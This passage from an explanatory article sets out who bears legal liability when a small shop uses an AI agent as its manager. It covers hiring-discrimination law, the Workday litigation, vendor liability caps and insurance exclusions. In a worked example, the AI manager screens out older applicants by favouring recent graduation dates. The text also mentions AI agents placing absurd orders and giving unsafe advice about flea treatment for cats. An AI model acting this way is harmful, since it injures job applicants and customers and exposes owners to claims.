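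A spending limit in the system prompt would not help the owner, since the wholesaler has never seen the prompt. It would probably help if she had told the wholesaler in writing that any order above $500 needs her signature, because the wholesaler would then have known that the AI manager had no authority to place this one.

The owner is also in a stronger position when the buyer noticed the mistake or should have, because courts are generally reluctant to let a buyer profit from such an error. The customer who ordered a Cybertruck for $1 from one of Andon Labs' agents would have struggled to enforce the deal. The customer who negotiated 30% off at the pet shop has a much better claim, because shops often give discounts like that.

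Courts have decided few disputes over contracts made by AI agents, so an older case about simpler software is a useful guide. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the deals, and B2C2, the trader that had profited from them, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. A program can't know that a price is a mistake, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program. It found that he had not set out to exploit an error.

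That test works less well for a language model, because nobody writes the rule it uses to accept a particular offer. If two AI managers agree on an absurd price while both owners are asleep, it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine.

### Hiring laws and the size of the shop

Unlawfully rejecting an applicant or dismissing an employee can cost much more than a bad order. When Luna recommended dismissing an employee in San Francisco, Andon Labs was the formal employer and would have had to defend the decision in court if the employee had sued. The laws that apply to a small shop depend largely on its location and how many people it employs.

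| Law | Applies to |
|---|---|
| US law against age discrimination | Employers with 20 or more employees |
| US laws against discrimination by race, sex, religion or disability | Employers with 15 or more |
| California's employment discrimination law, with its rules on automated decisions | Employers with five or more |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions, from January 2027 | Firms with about $28 million in revenue, or that handle or sell a lot of personal data |
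| Colorado's law on automated decisions, from January 2027 | Employers of any size |

The best-known case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is against a vendor. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, after its customers turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. The court decided that Workday can't be an "employment agency" but may be its customers' "agent", because they plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises the reasoning. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin also ruled that job applicants can sue over disparate impact by age, which occurs when a practice puts older people at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it to (HR Dive, 2026).

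More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to make them sue individually, describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. If Workday loses, applicants will have a second party to sue, but employers will remain liable for their own decisions.

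California's rules on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. They cover recruitment, promotion and dismissal, and they prohibit discrimination through a proxy, meaning a trait closely correlated with age or another protected characteristic. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, explains that an employer's tests for bias, or the lack of them, count as evidence in a dispute. This evidence does not decide the case on its own.

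Colorado replaced its earlier AI law in May 2026. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer whose software materially influences a decision about hiring, pay or dismissal must:

- tell people beforehand that it uses the software
- explain an unfavourable decision in plain language within 30 days
- let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision
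- keep records for three years

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the law has no exemption for small firms. The human reviewer needs training, must look at the underlying evidence and must understand the main factors behind the software's output. In a small shop, the owner would normally have to be that reviewer. Routine scheduling is exempt, so an AI manager can still draw up the rota without meeting these requirements.

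She may not face penalties soon. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the earlier law in court, and a judge paused enforcement of both that law and any replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. Enforcement was still on hold in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that such a statement doesn't bind him. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 40% of one employee's time. A rejected applicant can't sue over a missing notice, but can still sue for discrimination under older state law.

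The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk systems. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Forty applicants for one job

Suppose the pet shop is in California and has grown to eight employees. The owner asks her AI manager to find an assistant who is "energetic and up to date". Forty people apply, half of them aged 40 or over. The AI manager doesn't collect applicants' ages, but it favors those with recent graduation dates because it treats them as a sign of being up to date. It invites ten of the 20 younger applicants and two of the 20 older ones to an interview.

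The younger applicants had a 50% chance of an interview and the older ones 10%. If the AI manager had drawn the 12 names from a hat, the chance of picking two or fewer older applicants would have been

[C(20,0) × C(20,12) + C(20,1) × C(20,11) + C(20,2) × C(20,10)] ÷ C(40,12) ≈ 0.7%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. California's rules require a "substantial disparity" without defining it, but this one would probably qualify, and the owner would have trouble explaining why a pet-shop assistant needs a recent diploma.

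| Who might sue | Position in California |
|---|---|
| A rejected applicant sues the owner | Possible under state law, but not under the federal age law, which starts at 20 employees |
| A rejected applicant sues the vendor | Possible if the vendor has five or more employees and took over an employer's task, such as rejecting people; harder if it only sold a general assistant |
| The state sues the owner | Possible after an investigation by the Civil Rights Department |
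| The owner sues the vendor | Depends on her contract, which probably limits what she can recover |

A Colorado court would divide the fault between the owner and the developer, but the developer is liable only if the owner used the product in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If the developer's terms forbid hiring decisions and the owner let the AI manager sort applicants anyway, she would bear the liability alone. The developer might also not owe her the documentation that the law otherwise requires. An owner can check for such a ban by looking up "employment" in the developer's usage policy before she advertises a job.

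She might not have noticed the problem herself. The 12 people who came to the interviews may all have seemed suitable, and the other 28 applicants had no way to compare themselves with the rest. But if she had read ten of the rejected applications in her inbox, she would probably have wondered why the AI manager had turned down someone with 15 years' experience in pet shops.

To defend herself, the owner would need the advert, all 40 applications, the AI manager's rankings, the invitations and the system prompt as it stood that week. She should also record which model and version she used, and what she checked herself. She can't recreate the rankings later by asking the AI manager for its reasons. The software may not keep them for four years (Shopify's log lasts 18 months), so she should save a copy when she fills the job.

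She can also test for this bias without any technical skill. Before advertising the job, she could give the AI manager ten invented CVs, then the same ten with graduation dates 25 years earlier, and compare the rankings. The result would be evidence in her favour if she acted on it, but evidence for the applicant if she found a bias and used the AI manager anyway.

### Vendor contracts, insurance and cards

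Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous twelve months. An owner who pays $100 a month could then recover at most $1,200. If a job applicant's age discrimination claim cost her $30,000 in legal fees and a settlement, she would bear at least $28,800 of it. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and make the customer responsible for checking the output. Some AI companies promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but that promise doesn't extend to discrimination claims.

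Colorado voids contract terms that make the owner pay for the developer's own part in unlawful discrimination. This doesn't protect her if the AI manager buys too much litter or misprices the dog food.

Her insurance may have gaps too. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Suppose the AI manager emails a customer that a flea treatment for dogs is safe for cats. Some of these products contain permethrin, which can kill a cat. The law treats a pet as property, so the shop's general liability policy might normally pay the claim. If the policy includes the exclusion, the insurer could refuse because the advice came from an AI.

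An owner usually needs a separate employment practices policy to cover discrimination claims, and many small shops don't have one. At renewal the owner should ask her broker in writing whether each policy covers decisions and statements made by AI. A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, though a shop that spends $100 a month on software may not find it worth the premium.

Card rules protect a business owner mainly against other people's failures. If a wholesaler takes the money and sends nothing, she can dispute the charge. If her AI manager orders the wrong thing, the bank will probably treat the payment as authorised, because she gave it the card. The American rules that limit losses from unauthorised debit payments cover only consumer accounts, so the protection on a business account depends largely on the bank's terms. Her customers can also dispute the charges she makes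 as a seller, and a customer with a screenshot of the AI manager promising a refund has a good case.

Payment services generally hold the account holder responsible for what happens under her login. Newer systems for AI purchases could at least make disputes clearer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the buyer sign a digital record of what an agent may buy. The owner could use this record to contest a purchase outside her limits, but it would also confirm that she had agreed to anything within them.

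### Should vendors carry more of the cost?

Supporters of owner liability argue that people take more care when they have to pay for their mistakes. The committee's analysis of AB 316 makes this argument, and its author expected the law to encourage businesses to vet AI products before using them. The owner also chose to use the AI manager, wrote its instructions and keeps the profit. And a customer can easily find her, just as Moffatt could claim against Air Canada without knowing who had built its chatbot.

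Owner liability works only if the owner can do something about the risk. A rule of thumb from American negligence law, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, is that a precaution is worth taking when

B < p × L

where B is its cost, p the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose each shop has a 1% chance a year of a $30,000 claim because of a hidden bias in the model, so p × L is $300. An expert audit would cost the owner $2,000, and she would sensibly refuse to pay for it. The vendor could find and fix the bias for $200,000, which is $20 for each of its 10,000 customers. If only the owners are liable, nobody may take a precaution that would save far more than it costs.

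The vendor is also more likely than the pet shop to find the bias. The shop might hire one person a year, whereas Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. A pattern that looks like chance among 40 applicants would be obvious among 40,000.

If owners could tell which product was safer, they could solve this by paying extra for it and getting a proper guarantee. Because they can't, a careful vendor has trouble charging more for its product. The insurers' exclusions suggest that even professionals find the risk hard to price.

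The case against vendor liability is strongest where the owner caused the problem. She asked for someone "energetic and up to date", and the vendor had no chance to object. If the vendor had to pay for every bad result, she would have less reason to spend an hour reading rejected applications, a small precaution that only she can take. Vendors would also raise their prices or forbid hiring and other risky uses. Workday's related defence is that each customer switches on and configures the features it uses.

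The fairest arrangement is probably for the owner to compensate the customer or applicant, and for the vendor to reimburse the owner when the cause was a defect she could not reasonably have found. Liability caps now prevent most of that reimbursement. Colorado's division of fault comes close to this arrangement, but it covers only discrimination. To show that the vendor was mostly to blame, the owner would also have to hire an expert to examine a system she could not afford to have audited.

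Courts could presume a defect unless the vendor produced records showing otherwise. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, allows a similar presumption for software when proof would be excessively difficult. The directive compensates only individuals, so it might help the customer whose cat died but would not help a shop that lost money through its own AI manager.
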